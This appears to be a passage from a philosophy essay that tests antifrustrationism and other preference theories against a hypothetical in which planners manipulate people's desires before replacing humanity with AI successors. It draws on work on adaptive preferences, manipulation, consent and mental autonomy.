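The modern example of a harmless change comes from Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*. Ann, a teenager, longs to be the next big pop star, but her voice is terrible and lessons won't help. Zinke thinks her parents should try to change what she wants by encouraging her interest in painting or sport, or perhaps by introducing her to punk. Most parents would probably agree, though some would let her find out for herself.

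Zinke suggests a principle that fits this case, which is to satisfy the preferences people actually have and change them only if satisfying them is impossible. It would forbid removing the wish for humanity to continue while humanity could still survive. But Zinke admits that preference utilitarianism gives no reason to try satisfaction first. The reason seems to lie in people's autonomy, or in their authorship of their own preferences. Antifrustrationism has the same problem, because satisfying a desire and removing it both leave nothing frustrated. Planners could also exploit the principle by first making humanity's survival impossible, which would violate it, and then changing people's preferences, which it would by then allow.

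The principle also allows changing preferences that conflict. Ann, now an adult, wants to spend her honeymoon in the mountains, while her husband Ben wants the sea, and they can afford only one trip. Zinke thinks a friend should try to bring their preferences into harmony. Successionists and people who want humanity to continue also have conflicting preferences. But someone could resolve this conflict by removing the successionists' wish instead, which would mean changing far fewer minds, since there seem to be few successionists. If humanity then continued, nobody now alive would have a frustrated wish about whether it should. An antifrustrationist's only reason to prefer removing the wish for humanity to continue is that later generations would have disappointments of their own.

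### Three defences of adapted preferences

The philosopher Donald Bruckner thinks we should ask whether a person could keep a preference autonomously, however she acquired it. According to Breakey, Bruckner considers an adaptive preference rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. Breakey's example of Amy shows why this view is attractive. Amy's parents forced her to practise tennis throughout her childhood because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. As an adult she is free of them and still loves the game. Stopping her from playing would do her real harm, even though she would never have taken up tennis without her parents.

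Dietz holds that once people have a new desire, it is good for them to satisfy it, and Rosa Terlazzo has defended a similar view about adaptive preferences. Dorsey (2018) argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that if the usual examples are problematic, which he leaves open, it cannot be because the preferences are adaptive. This is plausible, since nearly everyone's preferences respond to their options in some way. Nussbaum herself thinks people are better off for having accepted that they cannot fly.

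Bruckner's and Terlazzo's defences work less well when a desire has disappeared. Terlazzo's defence gives a reason to satisfy people's current preferences, but people who no longer care whether humanity continues have no preference about it to satisfy. Bruckner's test could be applied by asking whether they endorse their indifference. They probably would if the change was thorough, since they would have no remaining wish that conflicts with it. The test would then support what the planners did for the same reason that it supports Amy's preference for tennis.

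### Nothing left to discount

Critics of adaptive preferences usually want to discount them. They think that if a woman is content with very little because she never expected more, her satisfaction should count for less than it seems to. If the fox in Aesop's fable has come to want not to eat the grapes he can't reach, they think satisfying that preference should count for little or nothing.

This remedy cannot help people who no longer wish for humanity to continue, because they have no preference to discount. Even if the planners made people want humanity to end, an antifrustrationist would already give no value to satisfying that wish, so discounting it would make no difference. Discounting can reduce the gain that the total preference view counts, but the successionist's argument depends only on there being no loss.

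Something does seem wrong with satisfying people by changing them. Dietz compares it to making our beliefs true by altering the world to match them. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, and the world is supposed to fit desires, so causing ourselves to want whatever we can get may look like cheating. But to object on behalf of people who have lost the wish, a critic needs to appeal to a preference those people do not have, perhaps the one they would have had if nobody had interfered, or the one they would have after informed reflection.

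### What people would have wanted

Suppose we count the wishes people would have had without the intervention as frustrated. In the example of the hundred people, the planners remove wishes with a total strength of 700. People would still have all of these wishes if the planners had done nothing, so the handover has a badness of 700, the same as if it had happened openly, and the planners gain nothing by removing the wishes.

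The test gives the right answer about the planners, but it covers too many cases. A man who recovers from heroin addiction would still crave the drug if his doctors had not treated him, and it would be absurd to count that craving as frustrated for the rest of his life. Amy would have wanted other things if her parents had left her alone, and she may not miss any of them. The test also fails if somebody else was ready to intervene. If a rival company would otherwise have drugged the hundred, the hundred would have lost the wish anyway, so by this test the first company's intervention made no difference.

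A critic could answer by setting aside only *wrongful* interventions, which would include the rival's but not the heroin treatment. But the critic then needs an independent account of which interventions are wrongful. Counting frustrated desires cannot provide one, because neither the planners nor the doctors leave any desires frustrated.

The resulting view is also no longer antifrustrationism, because Fehige counts only the preferences a world contains, not ones that people would have had. For people who once had the wish, an antifrustrationist could get a similar result by counting past desires, as Wessels does, instead of hypothetical ones. But that would not cover people who never had the wish, and it would not distinguish someone the planners drugged from someone who changed her mind after a good argument.

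Counting preferences people would have had may also undermine Fehige's claim that failing to create someone leaves her no worse off. If hypothetical preferences count, we need a reason to ignore those the uncreated person would have had. A critic could reply that only people who exist at some time matter. That seems reasonable, but it is a further departure from a theory that originally counted only the preferences that exist in a world.

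### What people would want on reflection

The other repair counts what people would want if they thought about it properly. In a passage that Zinke quotes, Richard Arneson describes a person's ideal preferences as the ones she would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. Brandt thought preferences could be criticised in a similar way. According to the abstract in Fehige and Wessels, he thought that reflecting on the facts could change a preference that came from a false belief, a temporary state of mind or a teacher's suggestion.

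This repair is much closer to antifrustrationism, because Fehige already counts the attitudes a person would have towards something if they represented it fully. It deals well with deception. If a campaigner falsely convinces a mother that human life will soon be unbearable, she may stop wanting humanity to continue, although she would want it again if she knew the truth. On this view, a handover would still frustrate the wish she would have if she knew the truth.

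Learning the facts does not help if the planners have changed people more deeply. Suppose the astronomer who wanted people to exist in ten thousand years has taken the drug. She can learn every relevant fact about humanity's prospects, including how she came to lose interest, and still not care whether anyone exists then. She may be furious that somebody changed her, yet not want humanity to continue.

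A successionist could also appeal to informed reflection. If he thinks people want humanity to continue out of ignorance or confusion, he would expect the wish to disappear once they understood what AI successors would be like. If he were right and only informed preferences counted, he could override people's present wish without frustrating any preference that counted. But planners have no good way to find out what eight billion people would want under Arneson's conditions, so they would be tempted to assume the answer that suited them.

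We could combine the repairs by asking what people would want if they were informed and reflected *before* anyone changed them. The astronomer would then get her wish back. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, explains why it is difficult to let the earlier person decide. Paul is a struggling artist who could become a successful banker with a banker's values. On a scale from 0 for the worst life he can imagine to 1 for the best, he now rates that future at 0.3, but he might rate it at 1 once he is a banker. If we use his present values, we judge the banker's life by standards he will have come to reject, but if we use his later values, we ignore his present interest in what kind of person he becomes.

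The drugged astronomer is an easier case than Paul because she is only indifferent afterwards and has no new values to weigh against her old ones. But planners could make their case more like Paul's by making people welcome the handover. Voorhoeve thinks it also matters how the change happens, such as whether someone subverted Paul's thinking or coerced him. He suggests looking for a different measure of welfare, based on goods that people with many different values can recognise.

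Someone could accept a list of this kind and still deny that anything good makes up for what is bad. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes one such view, objective list minimalism, which can count a violation of autonomy as bad in itself. On such a view, the planners make the world worse by removing people's wish, even if no desire remains to be frustrated. The view keeps antifrustrationism's pessimism but gives up its claim that only frustrated preferences count. An antifrustrationist who wants to keep that claim can use the test of informed reflection, but the test fails if the drug is thorough enough.

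### Four ways to be without the wish

People facing a handover might have no wish for humanity to continue, for very different reasons. To compare these cases fairly, we can assume that in each one the hundred also lack every other desire the handover would frustrate, such as the wish for great-grandchildren.

In the first case, AI systems built by an earlier generation have made humanity's replacement unavoidable. Everyone responsible is dead, and the hundred slowly come to accept it. In the second, humanity could survive, but planners who want to replace it put a drug in the water. In the third, the hundred think hard about what they value, hear the best arguments on both sides, and decide that they no longer want humanity to continue. In the fourth, the planners raise a hundred children so that they never form the wish, and carry out the handover when the children have grown up.

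| Case | Badness if lost wishes stop counting | Badness if past wishes count in full | Would the hundred have the wish if nobody had interfered with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They come to terms with it | 0 | 700 | No |
| Planners remove the wish | 0 | 700 | Yes |
| They reason their way out of it | 0 | 700 | No |
| Planners raise them without it | 0 | 0, apart from earlier generations' wishes | Probably |

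If lost wishes stop counting, antifrustrationism treats all four cases alike. If past wishes count in full, it distinguishes the children from the others, but this is the wrong distinction, because it treats drugging people as no worse than persuading them with good arguments. Only the last column separates the planners' two projects from the rest, and that column depends on wishes that nobody has at the time of the handover.

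The first case is even worse for the antifrustrationist if a wish becomes frustrated as soon as the outcome is certain, as a defender of the overlap requirement might say. People can come to terms with an unavoidable replacement only after it has become unavoidable, and by then their wish is already frustrated, so honest acceptance has a badness of 700. If planners secretly drug people to remove the wish *before* making the handover inevitable, the badness is 0, so the theory would rank the secret drug above honest acceptance.

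In the third case, the hundred change their minds in response to reasons, not a lack of options, since humanity could still continue if they wanted it to. This is therefore not really a case of adaptation. Their change of mind may still be a mistake. If it rests on false beliefs about what the AI successors would be like, informed reflection might restore the wish, and the handover would then frustrate it.

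The children are the hardest case. Everyone gets many of their desires from an upbringing they did not choose, and parents who take a child to church or football shape what the child will want. There is no neutral childhood to compare with the one the planners provide, which is why the entry in the last column is only "probably". Epictetus described girls who heard men call them "mistresses" from the age of fourteen, concluded that they were good only for giving men pleasure, and put all their hopes in their appearance. Breakey thinks they would not endorse those hopes if they knew what other lives were possible. The planners' children might likewise come to care about humanity's future if they learned more about it. But if they knew everything relevant and still did not care, it would be hard to find a wish of theirs that the handover frustrates. The objection would then have to be that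 the planners chose this upbringing so that nobody would oppose them.

A variation on Zinke's example shows why it matters who closed off the option. In the original, Ann's parents did not take anything from her. Suppose instead that Ann has a wonderful voice, and a rival singer's manager secretly ruins it. He then feels sorry for her, pays for painting lessons, and helps her forget about music. Ann ends up as content, and as free of frustrated desires, as she would have been if she had never been able to sing. But the manager cannot defend himself by saying that she no longer wants to be a pop star, because he is the reason she had to stop wanting it.

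Elster's complaint about the fox applies equally to the manager and the planners. The planners cannot justify the handover by pointing out that nobody wants humanity to continue if they removed that wish in order to carry out the handover. When people come to terms with something that nobody can prevent, their acceptance isn't being used to justify anything. Relatedly, Breakey thinks an adapted preference can be a good reason for a person to accept what happens to her, but a poor reason for deciding what opportunities other people should have. Just as Ann's loss of interest in singing would not justify closing the music schools, the hundred's indifference would not show that later generations had no use for a future.

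The fox also stopped wanting the grapes because he could not reach them, whereas the planners remove people's wish for humanity to continue *so that* they can then take the option away. This supports Dorsey's claim that adaptation is not itself the problem. The planners' treatment of people is objectionable, and an antifrustrationist could agree while leaving the score at 0, by denying that an act is permissible whenever its outcome is at least as good as the alternative.

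## Manipulation, consent and the desire not to be changed

Almost everyone would object if planners put a drug in the water to stop people wanting humanity to continue, but hardly anyone would object if a philosopher's book argued them out of it. An antifrustrationist who wants to condemn only the planners has to explain how the two cases differ, and then show how that difference can matter morally if only frustrated desires make a world worse.

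### Four ways to stop a man drinking tea

Birks and Douglas (2017), in *Two Ways to Frustrate a Desire*, imagine that Andrew has made a cup of tea and that Beata, who thinks caffeine is bad for him, wants to stop him drinking it. She could pour it into a plant pot while he looks away. She could release a spray that removes his desire for the tea. She could hypnotise him, so that it seems to him that he changed his mind on a whim. Or she could tell him, correctly, that tea is bad for his health, which might stop him wanting it.

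Pouring the tea away doesn't change Andrew's desire for it, much as an open handover wouldn't change people's wish for humanity to continue. The spray and the hypnosis remove the desire, and many people would think them worse. But telling Andrew the truth also removes it, and that seems unobjectionable. Hypnosis works through his eyes and ears, so the difference can't be that the spray works without him perceiving anything. Nor can it be that he could resist an argument but not a spray, since a good enough argument may leave him no choice but to change his mind. The best explanation Birks and Douglas find is that the truth about tea engages Andrew's own thinking, while the spray and the hypnosis change what he wants without it.

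Other writers make a similar distinction. *Protecting Minds* (Douglas, 2026) defends a right against mental interference, which protects people from some changes made through processes that don't respond to the reasons for or against the change. Examples include subliminal images and the loot boxes that condition players of computer games. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* analyses a similar right as the right to form one's attitudes in light of reasons. Rational persuasion, then, means giving people considerations relevant to a question and leaving them to judge. The philosopher's readers could have found the arguments bad and gone on wanting humanity to continue.

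Therapy and education do not fit this definition neatly. An antidepressant changes how a patient feels without giving her any reason to feel differently, and small children learn to share long before they could follow an argument for it. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* includes Bublitz and Merkel's distinction between direct interventions, which reach the brain by some route other than the senses, and indirect ones, which a person perceives. This groups antidepressants with the drug in the water, and talking therapy with propaganda. More plausibly, therapy is acceptable because the patient wants to change. A man who goes to a clinic about his heroin addiction usually wants to lose the craving, whereas the planners' victims do not want to lose their wish for humanity to continue.

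Small children cannot ask for an education in this way, but a good education leaves them able to question it. A history teacher who gets a class interested in the Roman republic has not failed if some pupils later decide it is dull. Planners who raised children never to want humanity to continue would succeed only if the children never came to want it.

### Nagging, sulking and lying

People often try to change each other's minds by methods that fall between rational argument and drugging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons and might now try charming her, making her feel guilty, nagging her or threatening to sulk. Most people would call these tactics manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what the tactics have in common.

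On one account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. This is too narrow, because Tonya can think about Irving's sulking, decide to give in, and still be manipulated. Widening the account to cover every non-rational influence makes it too broad. Someone who dresses up for an interview hopes to impress the panel with poor evidence of what he is usually like, but hardly anyone would call that manipulative.

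Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. A teenager who nags for a new phone is a hard case for this definition, since the parents know what is going on. Other accounts treat manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that apply to them, as Iago does when he makes Othello jealous without cause. Peer pressure is a hard case for this view, since teenagers who press a friend to smoke may not be tricking the friend.

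If manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion, peer pressure is easy to explain. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who takes a drug only because refusing would upset the doctor. Iago is harder to explain this way because he deceives Othello without pressuring him, and most people who write about manipulative pressure accept that there are other kinds of manipulation. Noggle has since tried to treat both pressure and trickery as ways of getting people to make mistakes, including the mistake of giving in against their better judgement. But parents who give in and buy their child a phone to get a quiet house may not be making a mistake.

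Michael Klenk focuses instead on the manipulator, who he says doesn't care whether a method of influence reveals any reasons to the person influenced. This account could cover an algorithm that learns to keep people on a website, even if nobody intended it to manipulate them. It may also cover a party host who plays cheerful music without considering whether the guests have any reason to be cheerful. Shlomo Cohen concludes that no definition of manipulation will work and that cases of it only resemble each other to varying degrees.

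Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators exploit people's capacity to respond to reasons in order to make them respond badly. It is hard to say which reasons matter. A campaigner might make people feel guilty about what humanity has done to animals, hoping that they will welcome humanity's end. If the guilt is deserved, whether this is manipulation seems to depend on whether humanity's record is a good reason for ending humanity, which is the question in dispute.

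On Renzo's account, the drug in the water is not manipulation, because it makes no use of people's judgement. *Enslaving Minds* also treats direct modification of the brain as distinct from manipulation, though both disrespect people's mental autonomy. The label matters little here. Below, "manipulation" covers both the drug and the dishonest campaign, because neither lets people judge the reasons for themselves.

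### The wish to be left alone

In the example of the hundred people, survival scored 300, open replacement 700, and removing people's desires before replacing them 0. Those scores left out people's desires about their own desires. Suppose each of the hundred also wants, with a strength of 4, that nobody tamper with what they want. Survival and open replacement involve no tampering, so their scores stay the same. Removing the wish for humanity to continue frustrates this second-order desire in all hundred people, so its score rises from 0 to 400, which is worse than survival.

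An antifrustrationist can therefore object to the planners without adding anything to the theory. The second-order desire also distinguishes the planners from the doctors at the addiction clinic, and it explains why the philosopher's book is usually harmless, since few people want protection from good arguments. A believer who avoids books that might weaken his faith is an exception, and an antifrustrationist has to count arguing with him as frustrating a desire.

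The figure of 400 is invented, and if it were 250, the planners' scheme would again rank above survival. But Yu's *Hidden Desires* gives a reason to think such desires are common and easy to overlook. It adapts Dorsey's example of Faith, an air force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the final tests and succeed, or take a pill that makes her want to be a pilot on Earth instead. In Yu's version, the new desire is exactly as strong as the old one. Faith gets what she wants either way, yet becoming an astronaut still seems better for her.

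Yu's explanation is that readers credit Faith with desires the story does not mention. She probably wants to keep the ambitions that make her who she is, to avoid having her psychology changed by artificial means, and to live a meaningful life. She can have these desires without thinking about them, as long as she is disposed to recoil from the idea of losing her ambition or to act to prevent it.

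Yu supposes that Faith's ambition has a strength of 5 and that she has one hidden desire, with a strength of 3, to keep it. On the total preference view, becoming an astronaut scores 5 + 3 = 8, and taking the pill scores 5 − 3 = 2. If the pill also made her want, with a strength of 3, to have lost her old ambition, it would score 5 − 3 + 3 = 5. If that desire had a strength of 6, the pill would score 5 − 3 + 6 = 8, and Yu accepts that Faith's own good would then give her no reason to prefer either option.

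An antifrustrationist can avoid that concession. On this view, satisfied desires add no value, so no number of new ones can make up for the desire of strength 3 that the pill frustrates. Becoming an astronaut frustrates no desires.

But this works only if people have the hidden desires, and Yu admits that they sometimes don't. A small child who wants chocolate ice cream probably wouldn't mind coming to want vanilla and getting that instead. People who care deeply about humanity's future would presumably hate to lose their wish for it to continue, but someone who has hardly thought about it might object only to artificial means. Yu observes that people aren't disturbed to find that they like classical music more because their friends play it, but would be if a drug had caused the change. A slow and friendly campaign might therefore remove some people's wish for humanity to continue without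 frustrating any desire about how their minds change.

### Starting with the highest desire

Zinke thinks the objection from second-order desires can be answered. Suppose Ann, the would-be pop star, also wants nobody to change her ambition. Someone who means to change it should first remove this second-order desire. Doing so does not frustrate the desire, because her ambition is still intact, and by the time the ambition is removed, Ann no longer minds. If she has further desires about her second-order desires, the person must start with the highest-order one, or change them all at once if there is no highest.

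Planners could treat the hundred in the same way, first making them indifferent to tampering and then removing their wish for humanity to continue. If removed desires stop counting, the score is 0 again. This result is disturbing because the planners do better by intruding further into people's minds.

The method may be harder to carry out than it sounds. To explain how open replacement could frustrate anybody's wish, a defender of the overlap requirement had to treat a wish as frustrated once the outcome becomes certain. If one dose removes people's objection to tampering and, an hour later, their wish for humanity to continue, they still object when they swallow it, and the loss of the wish is already certain. By the defender's standard, the planners have frustrated the objection, and the score is 400. Changing everything at once fails for the same reason. The planners would have to remove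 the objection, then pause while they could still call off the rest, before continuing.

Zinke mentions a possible exception in a footnote. Someone might want nobody to interfere with any of her desires, including this one, and a planner could not remove that desire without frustrating it. Zinke is not sure that self-referential desires make sense, but people seem to have something like them. Someone who says "don't mess with my head" would be unlikely to accept being made to stop minding first.

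Even then, Zinke thinks the satisfaction of a person's other preferences might outweigh the frustration of this one. An antifrustrationist cannot appeal to this. If the hundred's desire not to be tampered with is self-protecting in this way, only preventing more than 400 units of frustration elsewhere could make up for frustrating it. Ending humanity prevents 300 in the example, but it would prevent more if the human future were longer or unhappier.

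If past desires count in full, the order in which the planners remove desires makes no difference. Either way, they frustrate the original desires (700) and the desire not to be tampered with (400), for a total of 1,100.

| What happens | Overlap requirement | Strength times duration | Past desires count in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity continues | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Open replacement | 700 | 700 | 700 |
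| Planners remove the original desires after ten years but leave the objection to tampering | 400 | 575 | 1,100 |
| Planners remove the objection and then the original desires after ten years | 0 | 275 | 1,100 |

In the last column, secretly changing people is worse than replacing them openly, just as spraying Andrew seems worse than pouring away his tea. Birks and Douglas likewise assume that someone can frustrate a desire even if it is gone by the time the desired thing would have happened. In the middle column, the planners' more thorough method comes out slightly better than survival, but only if they act soon. Each year that people have all these desires adds 27.5 to the score, so waiting until the eleventh year would bring it to 302.5.

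### A rule against changing people

An antifrustrationist can instead reject premise 4, so that the verdict does not depend on how strongly people object or how we count lost desires. Fehige's theory ranks worlds, so someone could accept its ranking of the planners' world and still hold that nobody may manipulate people to bring that world about.

Some arguments for such a constraint do not rely on ranking worlds. In *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, Douglas (2024) describes a series of apparently wrongful interventions in people's minds and argues that five promising explanations do not fully account for the wrongness. He concludes that people have a right against mental interference. The later book adds an argument from self-ownership, which holds that people own their minds because they own themselves.

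It is harder to decide how strict the constraint should be. In one version of the story about Irving and Tonya, she is a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city and he is an interrogator. Few people would forbid him to play on her emotions to find it, so most philosophers think that sufficiently serious considerations can outweigh the wrong of manipulation. But an antifrustrationist may have to regard the end of humanity as preventing a vast amount of frustration over thousands or millions of years. If large enough benefits can outweigh the constraint, this one might. To protect the hundred, the constraint would have to be close to absolute, at least for changes as deep as the ones the planners make.

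Birks and Douglas suggest another kind of limit. Joseph Raz held that acting autonomously has no value in itself when the action is bad overall. They tentatively extend this to thought, so that autonomously maintaining a desire to torture kittens has no value either. If so, the value of autonomy cannot explain why removing that desire would be worse than locking the kittens away. A successionist could say the same about the wish for humanity to continue, arguing that it prevents something better. An antifrustrationist would struggle to disagree, because if removed desires stop counting, the best available score is 300 while people have their wish and 0 once the planners have removed it.

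St. Jules objects that a constraint on one's own acts gives no reason to stop anybody else. A researcher who discovered the planners' scheme would have to refuse to take part, but could let them carry on. The obvious reply is that people have reason to stop an assault as well as not to commit one, and a right against mental interference could likewise give them reason to stop someone drugging the water. This reply is awkward for an antifrustrationist if the world would be better after the planners succeeded, because the researcher would have a duty to try to stop them while having reason to hope that she failed.

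St. Jules also finds it odd that concern for people would lead us to forbid something supposedly better for them. Yu describes a man who strongly wants to be taller and never will be. If a friend could secretly make him content with his height, he would have one less frustrated desire, yet a constraint would forbid it. Defenders of the constraint can reply that respecting people is different from benefiting them. Doctors let competent patients refuse operations that would help them, and the man's friend may suggest that he think less about his height but has no right to drug him.

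This second complaint mostly doesn't apply to the example of the hundred. If humanity continues, the hundred have no frustrated desires, so the planners cannot make them better off by changing their desires. A rule against tampering would stop the planners from using the hundred to spare later generations disappointment, and most people accept many such rules.

### Mistakes, trust and precedent

Even planners who recognised no constraint could have practical reasons to leave people alone. They might misjudge what people want or whether the drug had worked, since people can seem indifferent and still wish for humanity to continue.

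But only considerable doubt about whether the drug works would change the ranking. Suppose the drug either removes every desire that the scheme would frustrate or does nothing, and the planners cannot tell which. If it does nothing, the handover frustrates desires worth 700. If *p* is the chance of this, the expected badness of going ahead is 700*p*, compared with 300 for survival. Planners who minimise expected badness would leave people alone only if *p* were above three-sevenths, or about 43%. A better argument for caution is that the planners could learn more by waiting before they did something they could not reverse. They might find, for instance, that later generations would be much less disappointed than the planners had assumed.

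Manipulation also damages trust. If people learned that someone had drugged the water, they might stop trusting their doctors, their government and one another, and many plans that depend on cooperation would fail. Officials who had rewritten people's desires for a good cause might also do it again for a worse one.

These are good reasons not to manipulate people in a society that will carry on afterwards. They are weaker when the manipulation succeeds in secret and humanity ends soon after, because few people will be left to feel betrayed and no later human government will follow the example. The AI successors might follow it, manipulating each other's desires as the planners manipulated people's. That would matter to an antifrustrationist only if the successors have desires that can be frustrated.

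### Asking first

The planners could avoid much of this by asking for permission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, people give valid consent when they are capable of deciding, understand what is involved and agree voluntarily. Without such consent, a substantial intervention in a capable adult's body or private sphere is impermissible unless it averts severe danger to others. A planner might claim this exception on behalf of later generations, but those generations would exist only if the planners did not intervene, whereas the people protected by a quarantine will exist anyway.

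Suppose the planners offer each of the hundred a pill and explain everything, including the handover that will follow. People who want humanity to continue have a reason to refuse, since taking the pill makes this less likely. But a few might accept. A woman might think her attachment to her own species is a prejudice and wish to be rid of it, as a smoker might wish not to want cigarettes. If she takes the pill, nobody has tampered with her against her will, so her desire not to be tampered with is not frustrated. Even if past desires count in full, the loss of her wish and the handover then add 7 rather than 11 to the badness of the world. It is hard to see what right anyone would have to stop her.

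The case would be different if the planners told her only that the pill relieves anxiety about the future, because she would then have agreed to feel calmer but not to make humanity easier to replace. It would also be different if they announced that they would replace humanity whatever anyone said, and offered the pill as a comfort. Birks and Douglas describe a similar dispute about offering criminals early release on condition that they take mind-altering drugs. Some critics think the offer is coercive, but the dominant view is that an offender can give valid consent despite the pressure. That view is easier to accept if the state is entitled to keep the offender in prison anyway, whereas the planners would have no right to do what they threatened.

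People can also change their minds after agreeing. Sun (2025) argues in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?* that people can always revoke consent to the use of their bodies, because such consent exists partly to protect bodily integrity. The same is plausibly true of consent to changes in one's mind, and if so, the woman must be free to stop halfway. But once she has lost the wish, she has also lost her main motive for asking to have it back. A waiting period before the pill would therefore protect her more than one between the pill and the handover.

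### Approval after the change

The planners might skip the explanations and instead point out that people are content once the drug has worked. The philosopher Eric Chwang argues that if consent given beforehand can make an intervention permissible, consent given afterwards sometimes can too. This would help to justify research in emergencies, when doctors cannot ask an unconscious patient. The usual objection is that rights would protect people little if an intruder could act first and wait to see whether they agreed. Someone who takes a bicycle without asking and gets the owner's blessing a week later may have been forgiven, but still took it without permission.

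Chwang may be right about the emergency patient, but that patient wakes up with her own values and judges the treatment by them, whereas the planners' victims judge the drug by values that it gave them. If approval produced this way counted, the planners could justify any intervention by including something to make people approve of it. A drug that only made people indifferent would not even produce approval.

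### Deciding for everyone

Now suppose that ninety-nine of the hundred freely take the pill and one man refuses. If removed desires stop counting, the handover frustrates only his wish for humanity to continue and the desires that depend on it, with a combined strength of 7. Survival scores 300, so antifrustrationism ranks the handover far above it. If forty-two people refused, the handover would score 294, and a forty-third refusal would make survival the better outcome. The number needed depends on how disappointed later generations would have been, not on majorities or rights.

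The ninety-nine can consent to changes to their own minds, but they cannot consent for the man who refused, and the handover would end his world as well as theirs. A successionist could reply that majorities often bind minorities, as when governments go to war without unanimous support. But people who lose a vote can usually campaign to reverse it, and a handover would leave nobody to do so. The successionist might add that letting humanity continue imposes life on later generations, who never agreed to be born. That is true of every birth, though, and few people think that parents need a child's permission to have it.

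Even if every adult agreed, the question of children's consent would remain. Parents can consent to an operation on a daughter because it is for her good, but they could not consent on that basis to her replacement, or to the removal of a wish she is still too young to have formed.

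## Whether other theories of desire avoid the conclusion

Other theories of desire have trouble with the planners' scheme too, not just Fehige's. His seems especially vulnerable because, under it, the planners get no credit for granting people's wish that humanity continue. But under the most familiar of the other theories, the planners could have reason to change people even more.

### Wanting whatever happens

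On the total preference view, planners who remove a wish they could have granted lose the value of granting it, but they can make up the loss by giving people new wishes and satisfying those. Rawls objected to such exchanges and called people who would accept them "bare persons".

In a 2006 example that illustrates the charge, Arneson imagines that he is married, has family and friends, and is devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would painlessly erase these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. These are easy to get, so over his lifetime he would get more of what he wanted. The total preference view implies that the pill would be good for him. It also implies that, if the gain were large enough, the pill would be good for him even if someone slipped it into his coffee against his wishes.

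Zinke imagines a machine that similarly deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and then makes her want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she passionately wants it to be even. If total satisfaction is all that matters, people have a duty to plug themselves and everybody else into the machine. An antifrustrationist could stop after the deletions, because on that view a person with no unsatisfied preferences is already as well off as possible.

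The example of the hundred people shows how much the two theories differ as a result. Suppose that later generations would have satisfied desires with a total strength of 900, as well as the frustrated ones with a strength of 300. The hundred's own desires, including their objection to tampering, have a strength of 1,100, so on the total preference view, survival is worth 1,100 + 900 − 300 = 1,700. Suppose also that the planners can implant in each person a wish of strength 25 that AI systems replace humanity. The table assumes that lost desires do not count and leaves out whatever the AI successors might want.

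| What happens | Value on the total preference view | Badness under antifrustrationism |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity continues | 1,700 | 300 |
| Planners remove the original desires, then replace people | −400 | 400 |
| Planners do the same but also implant the wish for replacement | 2,100 | 400 |
| Planners remove the objection to tampering, then the original desires, then replace people | 0 | 0 |

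On the total preference view, removal alone is much worse than survival, but removal with the implanted wish is better than survival. A defender might doubt that anybody could want anything five times as much as the hundred want humanity to continue. But the planners could instead implant ten weaker wishes, perhaps about the date of the handover and the design of the machines.

*The Desire Machine* considers two ways to avoid such results. One is to approve a change to a person's desires only if it makes the desires she already has more coherent. This rules out using a drug to change desires suddenly, but it might allow a slow campaign in which each small change fits what people wanted the day before. It also makes growing up look like a mistake, because an adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of those she had at five.

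The paper's preferred solution is to weight each satisfied desire by how fitting it is, meaning how far its object is worth wanting. A passion for an even number of fish then counts for almost nothing. But to apply this to the implanted wish, we would have to know whether humanity's replacement is worth wanting, and Faggella thinks it is. Weighting desires this way also means that what is good for people no longer depends only on what they want.

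### New wishes in exchange for old ones

St. Jules argues that antifrustrationism overrides people's interests less than the total preference view does. The total preference view can favour leaving a woman's wish unsatisfied and making her want something else, if the new desire is strong enough and is satisfied. Antifrustrationism never favours this, so if the planners leave the hundred's objection to tampering in place, no number of implanted wishes will reduce the 400.

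Antifrustrationism can, however, favour leaving a desire unsatisfied in order to prevent another one. Suppose a man wants to visit Venice, but going would leave him with a hopeless longing to live there. If that longing would be strong enough, an antifrustrationist has to say that he is better off staying at home. St. Jules would not call this overriding his interests, because the gain comes from avoiding a desire that would otherwise have existed. The man might disagree, since he wants to go now and the reason against it is a desire he doesn't have yet. The hundred are in a similar position, because an antifrustrationist would weigh their wish for humanity to continue against the disappointments of people who do not exist yet.

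St. Jules's argument also depends on there being a frustrated desire that the new ones would have to compensate for. If the planners remove the objection to tampering before anything else, as in the last row of the table, they leave no such desire. Antifrustrationism then ranks their scheme above survival without any implanted wishes, while the total preference view ranks it far below. To reverse the total preference view's ranking, the planners would have to give each person new satisfied desires with a strength of more than 17. Antifrustrationism therefore gives better protection to people who still object to tampering, and the total preference view to everyone else, including those who have lost their objection.

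### Killing everyone and starting again

Planners who hold the total preference view may not need to change anyone's mind. If they replace the hundred openly, they frustrate desires worth 700 but respect the objection to tampering, worth 400, for a total of −300. If the AI successors' satisfied desires outweighed their frustrated ones by more than 2,000, open replacement would be better than survival on this view.

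*The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) uses cases of this kind to defend negative utilitarianism, the theory that we should only minimise suffering or other negative well-being. The usual objection is that this theory would make it right to kill everyone painlessly. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised the objection in 1955 against a similar theory of his own, and R. N. Smart presented it in English in 1958. A version of it applies to Fehige's theory, since an empty world contains no frustrated desires.

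Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, has implications that are at least as bad. On this view, it would be right to kill everyone on Earth and replace them with sentient machines whose total well-being was slightly greater. It would be right even to kill everyone in a paradise without suffering to make room for slightly happier beings. It would also be right to replace humanity with many more beings who had more happiness *and* more suffering than people do, if the balance were better. Negative utilitarianism forbids this last replacement.

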